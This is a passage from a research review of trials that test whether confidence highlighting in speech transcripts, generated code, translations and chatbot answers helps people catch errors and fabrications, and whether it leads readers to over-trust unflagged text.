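| Deepgram | 12% | 0.81 | 55% | 59% | 0.86 |
| Google | 24% | 0.94 | 41% | 50% | 0.68 |
| IBM | 15% | 0.77 | 52% | 60% | 0.84 |
| Rev AI | 8% | 0.87 | 49% | 64% | 0.87 |
| Speechmatics | 5% | 0.87 | 49% | 50% | 0.80 |
| SpeechText.AI | 13% | 0.93 | 54% | 41% | 0.69 |
| Whisper | 8% | 0.70 | 48% | 54% | 0.83 |

The flags missed about half the errors, and about half the words they marked were correct. In a Whisper transcript with 30 wrong words, for example, the highlighting would mark about 16 of them, along with about 17 correct words. End-to-end recognisers tend to be overconfident, so many wrong words get confidence scores as high as those of correct ones.

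These figures are better than a working system would achieve. Choosing the best threshold for a transcript requires the correct text, which an editor doesn't have. Whisper's best threshold also varied widely between transcripts (a standard deviation of 0.22). The figures exclude 7,489 omitted words, which have no score. Judging by the recognisers' error rates, these were roughly 18% of all errors. Counting them would lower the average recall from 52% to about 43%.

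In the second part of the study, 36 native German speakers each corrected three Whisper transcripts while listening to the recordings. One transcript had no highlighting, one had balanced highlighting (about 4% of the words) and one had heavy highlighting (13% to 21%), in random order. The highlighting was a wavy red underline beneath possible errors, as in a spellchecker. The researchers warned everyone that it could mark correct words and miss errors.

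| | No highlighting | Balanced | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in word error rate | 47% | 48% | 45% |
| Odds of editing a highlighted error, relative to other errors | – | 2.64 | 1.31 (not significant) |
| Usefulness of the highlighting, from 1 to 7 | – | 4.1 | 3.3 |

The small differences in the first row could easily be due to chance. Balanced highlighting seemed to influence which errors people edited, but they corrected no more errors in total. This fits Vertanen and Kristensson's finding that attention moves from unmarked errors to marked ones. But the evidence here is weaker than theirs, because the highlighted errors may have been easier to notice anyway. Vertanen and Kristensson could rule this out, since people without underlining found both groups of errors about equally often.

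Of 36 people, 18 preferred balanced highlighting, 16 preferred none and 4 preferred heavy highlighting. These add up to 38, so some people were probably counted twice. Of the 16 who commented on the highlighting, 10 found it irritating and 7 said they had started to ignore it.

### What the correction trial leaves open

Participants had to edit while the recording played and couldn't replay it. The researchers chose this design so that differences in effort between people wouldn't hide the effect of the highlighting. But it also meant that participants couldn't use the flags in the most obvious way, to find where to listen again. They corrected only about half of the errors, and lack of time may have limited them more than failure to notice errors. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann expect highlighting to be ineffective for unhurried editing too, because so many flags are wrong, but they didn't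 test this.

The transcripts were also fairly accurate, with word error rates of 5.5% to 6.3%. Worse transcripts would have had more errors to find, but confidence scores are often less reliable on difficult audio.

For fabrications, the trial's most important limits are that it counted all wrong words together and that participants could hear what the speaker said. Someone listening to the recording has a good chance of noticing an invented sentence, because it isn't in the audio. In the 2008 trial, participants had dictated the text themselves. A doctor reading a finished note, or a lawyer reading an interview transcript, may have nothing to compare it with. Flags could help these readers more, but wrong or missing ones could also mislead them more.

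### Highlights in code and translations

Generated code is a useful test because a programmer can run it to see whether it works. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues gave 30 programmers three short Python tasks, each with a faulty solution from OpenAI's Codex model. Each programmer did one task without highlights, one with highlights on tokens with a probability below 0.694, and one with highlights on tokens other programmers had tended to change. The two kinds of highlighting covered about the same amount of text in total.

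| | No highlights | Low probability | Likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (limit of 10 minutes) | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens that people edited | – | 26% | 65% |
| Other tokens that people edited | 21% | 19% | 13% |

Programmers did no better with low-probability highlights than with plain code. They were significantly faster with the edit-based highlights than with the low-probability ones, but the differences in tests passed could be due to chance.

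One task shows why the two kinds of highlights differ. The code was supposed to convert a number to base 7 but added an extra "0" to every result. The probability highlights marked correct words such as "class", "if" and "return", where the model could have continued in other ways. The edit-based highlights marked only the extra "0". These highlights were unusually accurate because the researchers had watched other programmers fix the same three solutions. The result shows what accurate highlights can do, but a tool for new code would have to predict the edits programmers would make.

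Accurate highlights helped professional translators less. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had 24 translators correct machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. One group saw no highlights. The others saw highlights based on the translation model's uncertainty, on a model trained to find errors, or on words that at least two of three other translators had changed.

None of the highlights made translators consistently faster. Most translators did not find them useful, even when the highlights came from other translators, and some called them distracting. Better detection may therefore not be enough to make translators want highlights. However, only three people in each language worked with each kind of highlight, and the effects varied. Italian translators with highlights edited more than twice as much text as those without, while Dutch translators with highlights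 edited a third less.

The highlights helped most clearly with 13 serious errors that the researchers had planted, such as reversed numbers and added negations. Translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of these, although most said that the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would have missed. The uncertainty-based highlights marked every planted error. This probably overstates how well they would mark the model's own mistakes, because the model hadn't generated the planted words and was likely to assign them low probabilities.

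### Confidence displays on chatbot answers

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested readers who had less to go on. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o mini. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw plain answers, and the others saw one of three uncertainty displays:

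- red shading on each word, based on token probabilities
- a diagram of the argument with the model's stated uncertainty about each step
- one uncertainty score for the whole answer

People agreed with the chatbot 73% of the time when its answers had shaded words, compared with 67% for plain answers. They agreed more often when it was right (89% against 83%) but also when it was wrong (57% against 52%), so their own answers were no more accurate. Words that are hard for a model to predict are often not the false ones, as the tests on biographies showed. Shading them may make the rest of a wrong answer look more reliable, though the study didn't test this.

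People checked answers less when they saw the diagram. They clicked on links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% for plain answers, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. One participant saw no need to verify because the tool had summarised the key information. The diagram also showed the reasoning in a new form, so the uncertainty scores may not have caused the change. None of the three displays improved accuracy.

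People also disagree about what a confidence score means. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

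The researchers then showed 5,151 people answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with different indicators of confidence or sources. The indicators slightly changed how accurate and trustworthy people thought the answers were, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answers were correct. The experiment measured opinions, so it doesn't show whether a confidence label changes how often people check an answer.

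### Do people trust unflagged text more?

*SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring spans of generated text, warns that readers may assume someone has checked the parts without highlights. The risk is greatest for confident fabrications, which are the least likely to be highlighted.

The drop from 82% to 71% in Vertanen and Kristensson's trial is the most direct measurement of this effect in these trials, but it comes from 16 people and isn't statistically significant. If the effect is real, how much harm it does depends on recall. Applying their percentages to the newer recognisers, people using AssemblyAI's scores (36% recall) would find about 79% of the errors with highlighting and 82% without it. With Rev AI's scores (64% recall), they would find 84% with highlighting and 81% without. A detector that caught only a quarter of the errors would reduce the share found from 82%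 to 76%.

People may stop trusting unmarked text so readily when they notice errors the flags missed. Some of the translators began to ignore the highlights and check every sentence after finding errors that weren't highlighted. But they had the original text to check against. Someone reading a chatbot's biography of an unfamiliar person has no easy way to discover that an unmarked date is invented, so their misplaced trust could last much longer.

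### Sending whole passages for review

Software could instead use confidence scores to choose passages for a person to check, without colouring any words for the final reader. None of these trials compared the two approaches directly, but *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar. In that study, 18 people reviewed long chatbot answers and could make only five checks per answer. One version labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. The other gave a ranked list of specific claims, with an explanation of what might be wrong with each and how to check it.

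| | Sentence labels | Ranked list |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 28.8 min | 22.3 min |
| Checks spent on claims that were correct (out of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgements about the checked claims | 62.5% | 72.5% (not significant) |

People using the list saved time and wasted fewer checks. The list combined ranking, explanations and advice, so the study can't show which helped most. The study also had no version without flags, and it didn't measure how many errors people missed in the rest of the answer. Six participants worried that the list fragmented their reading. One admitted to not reading the unmarked text very carefully, and another spent extra time checking it.

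Speech recognisers' confidence scores are more informative about whole transcripts than about single words. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann found that a transcript's average confidence correlated with its word error rate at −0.42 to −0.88, depending on the recogniser, while a single word's confidence correlated with its correctness at only 0.27 to 0.54. The two correlations aren't strictly comparable, but averaging hundreds of scores cancels out much of the noise. A company could use the averages to decide which recordings need a human transcriber, much as Google used confidence to decide which voice queries to send from a phone to a server.

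Averaging confidence over a whole transcript can hide a short fabricated passage, as it does in Whisper's log-probability check. The software would have to score short passages separately and send any suspicious ones for review.

By the earlier estimate, the best detector for HALAS that needs no correct transcript would flag about 92 of 1,000 ordinary clips, most of them by mistake. At 7.5 seconds each, the average for the collection that HALAS comes from, a person could listen to the flagged clips in under 12 minutes, compared with about two hours for all 1,000. The flags would be a nuisance to someone reading the transcript. A checker with the audio could dismiss each false alarm in a few seconds, but would have to stay alert through a dozen of them for every clip with invented text.
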